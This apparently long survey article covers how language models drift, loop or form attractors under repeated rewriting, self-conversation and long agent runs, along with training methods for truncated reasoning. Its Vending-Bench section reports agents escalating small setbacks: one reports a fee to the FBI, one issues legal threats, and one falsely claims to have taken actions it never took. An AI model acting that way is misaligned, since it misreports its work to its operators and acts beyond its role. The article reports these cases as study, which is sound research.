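In most of those conversations, the model still had the whole history. But when a model rewrites a text repeatedly, each step may receive only the latest version and a fixed request, such as "Rephrase this text", with all earlier versions cut off. If the tenth version leaves out a name, the model can only guess it when writing the eleventh. Users work this way when they paste each draft into a new chat for more polishing, as does software that summarises its own summaries.

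### Fixed points, cycles and attractors

Suppose a model rephrases an invented sentence several times, each time in a new chat:

| Round | Text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Before it got dark, the old keeper went up and lit the lamp. |
| 1 | The old keeper climbed the tower and lit the lamp before nightfall. |
| 2 | Before nightfall, the keeper climbed the tower to light the lamp. |
| 3 | The keeper went up the tower before dark to light the lamp. |
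| 4 | Before nightfall, the keeper climbed the tower to light the lamp. |
| 5 | The keeper went up the tower before dark to light the lamp. |

From round 2 on, the text alternates between two versions, which is a cycle of length two. A text that the model returns unchanged is a fixed point. A cycle or fixed point that many different starting texts lead to is an attractor. For example, a sentence about a young keeper might end in the same two versions, and readers couldn't tell from them how old the keeper originally was.

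The earlier proof that greedy decoding ends in a cycle also applies here if the length of the text is limited, but it doesn't explain why a cycle would have only two steps.

### Paraphrasing in circles

Two-step cycles occur in practice. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. In each round, the software generated ten candidates and passed the most probable one to the next round.

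To compare versions, they used edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, divided by the length of the longer text. Changing "lamp" to "lamps" takes one insertion, so the distance is 1/5. Their measure of periodicity is

τ = 1 − the average of d(T(i), T(i−2)),

where T(i) is the text after round i and d is the edit distance. If every version is identical to the one two rounds earlier, τ is 1. Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

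A fixed point would also give a τ of 1, so the score alone doesn't prove that the text alternates. Comparing every round with every other gives better evidence. Even-numbered versions resembled each other, as did odd-numbered ones, but the two groups differed. The cycles were usually inexact. In one GPT-4o-mini example about the US Senate, the versions from rounds 7 and 9 were identical except for the word "simple".

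Wang and colleagues say the alternation occurs because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. The request rules out returning B, so A is an obvious answer even though the model no longer has it. They tested this by also showing the model the previous version and requiring a text that differed from both. The cycle then had three steps, as the explanation predicts. Other reversible tasks, including translation back and forth (τ = 0.87), also produced two-step cycles.

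The cycles were hard to break. On paragraphs, Wang and colleagues tried a more demanding prompt and also edited 5% of the text after each round:

| Change | τ without it | τ with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for more varied grammar | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words at random | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Raising the temperature made the versions differ more, but the alternation continued until the output became nonsense. Switching at random among four prompts didn't stop it, and neither did switching among four models. Different models apparently favour similar wording.

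They recommend picking one of the candidates at random instead of the most probable one. This weakened the cycles with little loss of meaning, whereas picking the least probable candidate weakened them further but changed the meaning more. This result suggests that the original set-up made the cycles stronger than they would be in ordinary use, since a chatbot doesn't normally write ten answers and keep the most probable one.

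### Requests that allow the text to stay the same

Cycles are less likely if the model is allowed to leave good text unchanged. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times, and told it to keep any sentence that was already optimal. At temperature 0, the model returned every abstract unchanged after an average of 2.6 rounds. At the default temperature, it did so for 94% of them, after an average of 4.66 rounds.

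The prompt may not be the only reason for the fixed points, because the model and the texts also differed from those in the paraphrasing study. But prompts also matter when models rewrite code. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model repeatedly rewrote code to make it more readable, and with some prompts the code alternated between a few variants.

Some abstracts changed again after reaching a fixed point. At the default temperature, only 56% stayed the same in the last round. Even at temperature 0, 8% changed in that round, although the model had already returned each of them unchanged at least once. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so temperature 0 evidently did not make GPT-5.5 fully deterministic.

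The revisions seem to have done no harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, first and tenth versions of ten abstracts, rated the tenth best every time and judged the meaning intact.

### Telephone games

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested what survives when the request leaves more room for change. The experiment started from 20 human-written news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments. Six models each rephrased a text, took inspiration from it or continued it for 50 steps, with each output becoming the next input. In the third task the model passed on only its continuation, like a story program that keeps only the latest passage.

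One starting text was an angry message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the writer still ended the friendship, but in milder words. After 50 rounds in which the model wrote a new text inspired by the previous one, the result was a short essay on authentic relationships. After 50 continuations, it was a tribute to a dead friend.

Perez and colleagues used automatic measures of toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each one, they fitted a line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

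final value = I + s × initial value

For instance, if I = 9 and s = 0.25, a text with a difficulty of 4 ends at 10, one with a difficulty of 20 ends at 14, and one with a difficulty of 12 stays at 12. The attractor's position is therefore 12, or I/(1 − s) in general, and its strength is 1 − s, here 0.75. At a strength of 1, the final value does not depend on the starting text.

Continuing a text produced the strongest attraction and rephrasing the weakest. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties and quickly fell to nearly zero. To test whether the tasks differed because some gave the model more freedom, the team told Llama-3-8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom led to stronger attraction for every property except length. A higher temperature also strengthened attraction in the two more restrictive tasks, which fits the theory that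 a prompt loses its influence faster when there is more randomness.

The fitted line always gives a single position, which can be misleading. With the Llama 3 models, the positivity scores split into two groups, so a position between them would describe few of the texts. Two texts can also have the same toxicity and length without sharing any content.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B translate 450 English texts of 100–200 words into another language and back, 100 times. They measured changes in content by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check how many of the facts in each new version were supported by the original text.

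In one news item, a court had fined a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. When Llama repeatedly translated the item into Thai and back, the tenth version said that a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and by the hundredth, the money went to a small car. Each version reads like ordinary news, so a reader without the original would have no reason to suspect an error.

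Llama lost facts from news articles about 4.5 times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. When two models took turns and each round passed through four other languages, the factuality score fell to 0.054 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100, so nearly all of the loss occurred in the first ten rounds.

A lower temperature and a stricter prompt both slowed the loss of facts. In a translation test with 30 articles and French, the loss at a temperature close to 0 was small in the first two rounds and almost zero afterwards, while at temperature 1 facts kept disappearing. A prompt that forbade adding, omitting or changing details also preserved more facts than a plain request to translate.

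These results make repetition look less harmful, because once the wording stops changing, the text loses no more facts. Wang and colleagues likewise found that models with stronger cycles tended to preserve more of the original meaning. A cycle is still a failure if the goal is varied text, but it preserves facts better than continued drift does.

### Two copies of a model in conversation

When two copies of a model talk to each other, they can also end in a characteristic state, even though the whole conversation stays in the window. Each copy responds to text written by the same model, and no person is there to change the subject.

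Anthropic described the best-known case in its system card, or testing report, for Claude 4 (May 2025). It connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom", and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns. Nearly all of them soon turned to consciousness, a word that occurred an average of about 96 times per conversation. The copies then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji (including 2,725 spirals in one conversation) or empty messages that stood for silence.

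Anthropic had not trained the model to do this and called it a "spiritual bliss" attractor. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role. When the two copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching that state. The behavior therefore depended partly on a set-up that forced them to continue.

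One proposed explanation is that small biases accumulate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the conversations to AI images that turn into caricatures when a model copies them repeatedly. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the one before, thirty replies would make the conversation about 17 times as effusive. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the bias is towards spirituality.

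Later Claude models ended up on other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the same kind of test on seven models. The most common main topic was consciousness for Opus 4 (about 35% of conversations), performativity for Opus 4.6 (46%), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%) and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (50%). The figure for Opus 4 is much lower than in 2025, probably because the new test counted main topics rather than any mention of consciousness. According to *Section 7* of the summary, 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself.

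*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found the spiritual ending in other models as well as Claude. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reached it within the first half of a conversation and stayed there. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge. It had to assign each conversation to one of six phases, the last two of them spiritual or symbolic, so it may have found the pattern too readily.

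### A shared end state without agreement

Conversations have a shared end state when they end in the same manner whatever their subject. The speakers may still disagree about the subject, so researchers have to vary the subject and measure opinions separately to distinguish a shared end state from agreement.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted the average for its topic. In their plots, the conversations started close together and then moved to regions that differed by model.

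Their separation score is weak evidence for this. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final messages and those of its nearest neighbour by the first model's own spread. Ko and Geiping interpret values above 1 as separation, and all the scores were between 1.50 and 4.08. But the score can never be below 1. If two models both had final messages at −1 and 1 on a line, they would overlap completely and still score 2.

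The repeated runs are more convincing. Selected models returned to similar regions with three different random seeds, and conversations still separated by model when neither copy had a side to defend. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and Grok 4.1 rebutted its partner most often.

Opinions followed a different pattern. When different models debated, the opinions of those from the Gemini, GPT and Qwen families tended to become more neutral, but Grok's messages grew similar to its partner's while the two models' opinions stayed apart. A monitor that measures only text similarity could therefore wrongly count a shared style as agreement.

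A model's partner also affected where it ended up. On a scale from 0 (where the model ends up with a copy of itself) to 1 (where its partner normally ends up), Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. This resembles the earlier finding that a chatbot picks up the other chatbot's instructions from its messages.

### From short texts to long documents

Most of the rewriting experiments used a sentence, a paragraph or an abstract. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, used longer documents, usually of 3,000–5,000 tokens, from 52 fields of work. Each edit came with an instruction to undo it. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into one file per category and then merge the files by date. Each step was a separate session, so the model received the current documents but no record of earlier versions.

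After 20 steps, or ten such round trips, a perfect model would have restored the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. Each session also included 8,000–12,000 tokens of related but unnecessary documents. GPT-5.4 preserved 77.8% without them.

Length made a large difference to GPT-5.4:

| Document length | Preserved after 2 steps | Preserved after 20 steps |
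|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

If every page had the same risk of error regardless of the document's length, short and long documents would lose the same percentage on average, even though the long ones would contain more errors. When longer documents lose a larger share, either the model handles each page less reliably because there are more of them, or single errors affect a larger part of the document.

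The losses also did not level off. GPT-5.4 was down to 58.7% after 100 steps, although the decline had slowed. The quick convergence of GPT-5.5's abstracts is therefore a poor guide to long documents that go through many kinds of edit. The variety of edits seems to be part of the reason, since Laban and colleagues found that repeating one edit did less damage than rotating through several. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

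Short experiments also give the wrong impression of how the damage happens. About 80% of the loss came from round trips that each lost at least ten percentage points, while others left the document nearly intact. A user who checks the first few versions and finds no errors could still lose a fifth of the document in the next one.

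## 2025: Agents that follow their own earlier mistakes

A model that edits a document twenty times has twenty chances to damage it. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, used similar reasoning to make a general argument against language models. Suppose each new token has the same small probability e of leaving the set of acceptable answers, and that the text never returns to that set. A text of n tokens is then acceptable with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With e = 0.001, a 1,000-token reply would be acceptable 37% of the time and a 5,000-token reply less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded in 2023 that models that write token by token are "doomed", and repeated this at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

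In the same month, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same algebra to calculate how far a model gets. If each step succeeds with probability p, then H steps in a row succeed with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a success rate s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 80% probability |
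|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Sinha and colleagues read this as good news. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a trivial gain on a single-step test, but it lets the model complete ten times as many steps before it fails.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, whatever happened at earlier steps, and that the model never corrects a mistake. As Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that treating errors as independent is a strong assumption. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether the text might instead gravitate towards the truth. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats the assumptions as something to test by experiment.

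A little self-correction greatly changes the result. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 per step, but gets back on track with probability 0.2 at each step after that. In the long run, it is on track 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01) of the time, or about 95%. Without correction, its chance of still being on track after 500 steps is less than 1%. But mistakes could make further mistakes more likely, and then the formula would overestimate how often the model is on track after its first mistake.

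### A running sum

An agent can fail at a long job because it planned badly or lacked some knowledge. To rule out both causes, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word and must reply with the running total, without writing out any reasoning. In their sample prompt, "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, so the correct replies would be 88, 57 and −7.

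They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and three of Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 sequences each. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its sequences within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its sequences. For that to happen by turn 15, a model has to average no more than about 95.5% per turn.

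The models stayed near-perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, accuracy declined slowly, and less than on the full task. So the loss of accuracy comes mostly from keeping a running total while also doing something else.

Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy, which scores only the step from one total to the next. If a model had written 60 instead of 57, the reply −4 after "doubt" would still count as correct. A wrong total therefore doesn't by itself make later turns count as wrong. Turn accuracy still fell over time, which contradicts the assumption that accuracy is constant.

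### Planted mistakes

The fall could have come from the text getting longer or from the model's own errors building up in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured turn accuracy at turn 100. The histories were equally long, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

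Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which is an effect of length. It fell further when more errors were planted in the history. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. It resembles the self-reinforcement of repeated sentences, except that the totals keep changing and only the tendency to be wrong carries over.

Self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early, though. A sequence stops counting as a success at its first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistakes to imitate. The first mistake must come from the model's basic error rate and the length of the text. Self-conditioning affects whether more mistakes follow, which matters a great deal for an agent that could still repair its work.

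Larger models coped better with length but not with errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was free of errors, but they too got worse when it contained some. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of larger models being better at picking up patterns from their context. Training teaches a model to continue its context in the most likely way, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not test it.

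Reasoning before each answer did remove the effect. Qwen3's thinking models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason first, were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards right answers rather than likely continuations, and because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

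Gemma 3 models told to think step by step still became less accurate as the planted errors increased. Their history had to include their earlier reasoning, because without it they stopped reasoning altogether, so the comparison can't show whether training or the deletion of old reasoning protected Qwen3. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped little. Gemma 3 improved at first but ran out of context window sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

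Reasoning also let models do far more within one reply. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, none of the models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps.

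### One wrong number

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) looked at what happens after a single mistake. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed 400 records one at a time. Each reply had to include the number of records so far, the sum of two numbers and a warning if the record's code had appeared before. In 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps, the model never got the count wrong.

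Serval then edited one of the model's own replies, at about step 100, so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number, and after 16 to 20 more steps the count was still exactly 10 too high. Every later step was correct by turn accuracy, even though the count itself was wrong. The earlier replies, with the right counts, were still in the window. When the software put the correct count before each new message, all 20 runs recovered, usually after one step.

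Inserting a block of irrelevant text before each record also made the count go wrong at some point in every run, while the sums were about as accurate as before. A list of the codes that had already appeared was meant to help with spotting duplicates, but it also made the count fail in every run. So text that the software adds to help with one part of a task can cause errors in another.

Accuracy was not constant here either, as errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% of steps in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. At a constant 0.19%, the model would have an even chance of going about 365 steps without such an error, compared with about 63 at 1.1%. But the harder, long-distance duplicates could appear only late in a run, so time alone doesn't explain the rise. All these results come from one small model without reasoning, the kind that Sinha and colleagues found most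 vulnerable.

### Keeping only the recent turns

If old mistakes cause new ones, deleting them should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this by running Gemma 3 12B with a sliding window. The model stayed accurate longer when they kept fewer turns, so truncation prevented a failure in this case rather than causing one.

The task suits truncation unusually well, as they point out, because the model needs only the last total, the new word and the dictionary. Truncation also can't repair a mistake that the latest reply passes on. In Serval's experiment, a window that held only the last few replies would have kept the wrong count and dropped the correct ones.

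An agent usually needs to know more about its past than the last result. *DeLoop* (2026) compared ways of managing the history on 300 tasks from a collection called CodeGym, again with Qwen3-8B:

| What the model received | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Rolling summary | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Truncated history | 65.3% | 18.0% | 16.1 |

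Truncation more than doubled the share of tasks in which the agent looped, probably because an agent with no record of a failed attempt has nothing to stop it from repeating it. Truncation also didn't save money, because the extra steps raised the average from about 24,000 tokens per task to 35,000.

In two other tests, agents also generally did better when they could see more of their history. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents explore an image of handwritten digits through a small movable window. On the easier tasks, three Gemini models needed 7.2 to 9.4 steps on average when they saw only the current view and their own notes, but about 5.5 when they could see all their earlier views. *LMAct* (2024) reported that models tend to repeat their previous action, and tested hiding past actions from them in a navigation game. Even so, GPT-4o always did best with its past actions in view, and Gemini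 2.0 Flash almost always did better with the full history.

The same history therefore gives the model both mistakes to imitate and a record of what it has already tried. That record is of almost no use in the running sum, so cutting it does little harm, but it may be the most useful part of the context window in a search or a debugging job.

### Running a vending machine

Self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues searched failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated for cases where the agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They estimated that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). They caution that deciding which step in such a task was wrong is often a matter of judgement.

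In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) look more closely at how agents go off course. Their company, Andon Labs, had models run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders goods by email and has a second agent stock the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The software gives the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of history, but the agent can save notes and look them up later.

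Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218 over five runs. One person who tried the task for five hours reached $844. But Claude's worst run sold nothing and ended at $476, and every model had runs that failed.

The first mistake was usually small. An agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and, on the morning of that date, told its assistant to stock goods that would not arrive until later in the day. The assistant reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents treated it as a crisis. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime, and answered every further prompt by insisting that the business no longer existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of not delivering goods that had arrived, and threatened legal action every day, with deadlines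 that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing that it was advancing to the next day without calling the tool to do so.

These runs look like self-conditioning, since each message builds on the false claims before it. The logs alone aren't enough to prove this, because nobody reran the same situation with the false claims removed.

Backlund and Petersson asked whether the breakdowns came from the limited window. For each model they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the 30,000 tokens were full:

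| Model | Sales stopped | Window full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and the paper concludes that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the low correlation depends on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, it is 0.81. The higher figure doesn't prove that memory limits cause the breakdowns, because a model that uses few messages per day will reach both points on a later date.

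Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro typically stopped selling long before the software had deleted any of their history, so agents can break down with all of it still in the context window. The other seven models stopped after the window had filled up. Their input was no longer growing by then, which is evidence against growing length as the cause, but we would also expect this timing if deleted information played a part.

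In a second experiment that bears on this more directly, Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, and the model did worse with more history. This agrees with the sliding-window result for the running sum, but results varied too much between runs for five runs per setting to be conclusive.

Some runs recovered after a long derailment, but this was rare. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then inferred from the date of an email that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, so it tried again and made some sales.

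### Gemini plays Pokémon

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an even longer run, which the independent developer Joel Zhang set up and streamed live. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue, using text that Zhang's software extracted from the game's memory. It finished the game in 813 hours, during which Zhang kept adjusting the software. A second run without such changes took 406.5 hours.

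The model had room for more than a million tokens, but when the context grew well beyond 100,000, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal, and no controlled test supports it. It fits the other evidence that a long record of past behaviour makes a model more likely to repeat it, long before the window is full.

Zhang's software also summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns and condensed the summaries every 1,000. Shortening the history did not reliably remove mistakes, because false statements could get into the summary and the agent's list of goals. Google calls this "context poisoning" and notes that it could take a very long time to undo. In one case, the agent spent many hours looking for a tea to give to a thirsty guard, but the tea exists only in later remakes of the game.

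A second copy of Gemini reviewed the agent's play every 25 turns to catch such errors, but sometimes contributed to these fixations. The prompt for the second run included an instruction to act like a first-time player, and several false memories from other versions of the game did not recur. This instruction addressed the source of the mistake, while the reviewer could only respond to text that the mistake had already affected.

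### Does the argument survive?

Newer models are far better at running the vending machine. Andon Labs replaced the original test with a harder one that simulates a full year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The new test scores models on their final bank balance, so its results are not directly comparable with the old ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* ranking with an average of $15,515 over five runs, plus or minus $1,074. That margin would be much larger if even one run had collapsed early. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Andon Labs estimates that a very good human strategy could earn about $63,000, so models could still make much better decisions.

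These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's argument. An unofficial summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, reports that one run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output and that the software trims the history at 69,000 tokens. If every token carried the same risk of an unrecoverable error, a model would need a risk below about 1 in 87 million to have an even chance of producing 60 million tokens without one. It is much more likely that most errors in such a run do no lasting harm, or that the model corrects them.

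So the algebra is right, but it doesn't show that long output must fail, because both of its assumptions are false for real models. Accuracy can fall as a task goes on, which makes results worse than the formula predicts, while self-correction makes them better. Training has also reduced the error rate, and in the formula, halving a small error rate doubles the length a model can handle.

The argument still applies to tasks in which each step depends on the one before and nothing reveals a mistake. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate chains of physical events in three dimensions, and an error in one event can spoil the rest. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step chains as on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked inside OpenAI's Codex, which can run a program and fix what goes wrong.

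## 2025–2026: Training models to continue after their history is cut

In the DeLoop experiment, agents looped far more often once the software truncated their history. Ordinary training does little to prepare models for truncation because it seldom rewards them for writing down information before the software deletes it. Since 2025, several groups have included truncation in training. They delete most of the history at intervals while the model works on a problem, let it continue from what remains, and reward it if it succeeds. A model that writes down what it will need later succeeds more often, so training strengthens that habit.

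All of them use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

### Delethink, step by step

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, applied this to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Their method, Delethink, has five steps:

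1. The model reads the question and writes up to C tokens of reasoning.
2. If it has not finished, the software keeps the question and the last m tokens and deletes the rest.
3. The model continues from there with up to C − m new tokens.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model finishes or has written I chunks.
5. A program gives the attempt 1 point if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

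The model can therefore write at most C + (I − 1)(C − m) tokens. In the main experiment, C was 8,000, m was 4,000 and I was 5, which gives 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning. The model never has more than 8,000 of these tokens in its context at once, not counting the first 100, which the software keeps with the question because they may contain a plan.

The score at the end has to reach the chunks that came before it. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and every token of an attempt, in every chunk, receives the same value:

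A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is the attempt's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. If two of the eight attempts are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so tokens in the correct attempts get +1.73 and tokens in the others get −0.58. Nobody tells the model what to carry over. If restating an intermediate result just before the cut leads to correct answers more often than leaving it out, restating becomes more probable.

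Aghajohari and colleagues call this Markovian thinking, because what the model writes after each cut depends only on a text of limited length, as in the Markov chains described earlier.

### What the pinned question protects

A plain sliding window of 8,000 tokens would drop the question during the second chunk, and the model would continue its calculation without being able to check what it was meant to find. Delethink prevents this by pinning the question. The pinned part can also include the system prompt and the earlier conversation, so that a rule the user gave before the reasoning began stays in the context too.

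With these settings, the 4,000 tokens that survive each later cut are the ones the model has written since the previous cut, so its earlier findings are not protected. A result from the first chunk lasts only if the model repeats it in every following stretch of 4,000 tokens. Pinned text also takes up room in the window, and in a long chat the earlier conversation alone could fill it.

### Results

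Aghajohari and colleagues used Delethink to train R1-Distill 1.5B, a small reasoning model, on about 40,000 competition-style maths problems. They also trained the same model in the ordinary way, with up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning, all in view. Delethink scored higher on three sets of competition problems and about the same or slightly higher on science questions and programming, which it was not trained on. They had tuned the training settings for the ordinary method and reused them for Delethink, so the comparison does not favour their own method. A third model, which could write only 8,000 tokens in total, scored 5.5 percentage points lower than Delethink, so the extra reasoning was evidently useful even though the Delethink model never had all of it in view.

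The models differed more when they could write more than they had in training. The ordinary model stopped improving at about 24,000 tokens, while Delethink kept improving up to 128,000. Delethink needed up to 140,000 tokens to solve some problems from AIME 2025, an American maths competition.

Part of this benefit comes from cutting the text while the model is in use, however it was trained. When Aghajohari and colleagues applied Delethink's cuts to the ordinarily trained model, its score on AIME 2025 rose by nearly 4 percentage points, almost as much as it had gained from its whole training. They suspect that a model is less likely to end its response when it has only a short text in view.

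Making a model write more while keeping its full history had the opposite effect. Each time R1-Distill 1.5B finished, the software removed the ending, added the word "Wait" and had the model continue. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29.3% to 24.6%. On one geometry problem, the model found the correct answer, 113, and confirmed it after two restarts. After the next restart, it reconsidered steps it had already settled and ended with 15. The model drifted even though none of its history had been cut. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, did slightly better with the restarts than without them.

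### The cost of long reasoning

With all the reasoning in view, each attention head makes about n²/2 comparisons between tokens for a text of n tokens, or 288 million for 24,000 tokens. Delethink reaches the same length in five chunks of 8,000 tokens, which take 32 million comparisons each, or 160 million in total. For 96,000 tokens, keeping all the reasoning in view takes 4,608 million comparisons, and Delethink takes 736 million.

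The actual savings are smaller because the model has to process the carried-over tokens again after every cut. To produce 24,000 tokens of reasoning, it processes 40,000. Delethink therefore needs more computation in the rest of the network, where the work per token is constant. Overall, it needs slightly more computation than ordinary reasoning below about 30,000 tokens and less above that.

Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training at an average reasoning length of about 94,000 tokens takes 7 H100-months with Delethink and 27 without it. An H100-month is one month's use of an Nvidia H100 chip. They projected the figure of 27 from the measured time of single training steps because they could not afford to run ordinary training at that length. They did train a model using Delethink with a limit of 96,000 tokens, by raising I from 5 to 23. After only 150 further steps, the model solved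 49% of the AIME 2024 problems, using 36,000 tokens on average.

### Untrained models and small carry-overs

R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters kept most of their accuracy when the cuts were introduced without any training, so Delethink had correct answers to reward from the start. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B also came close to their normal scores with chunks of 16,000 tokens, but lost more with chunks of 8,000. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-OSS-120B solved 161 with the cuts and 159 without.

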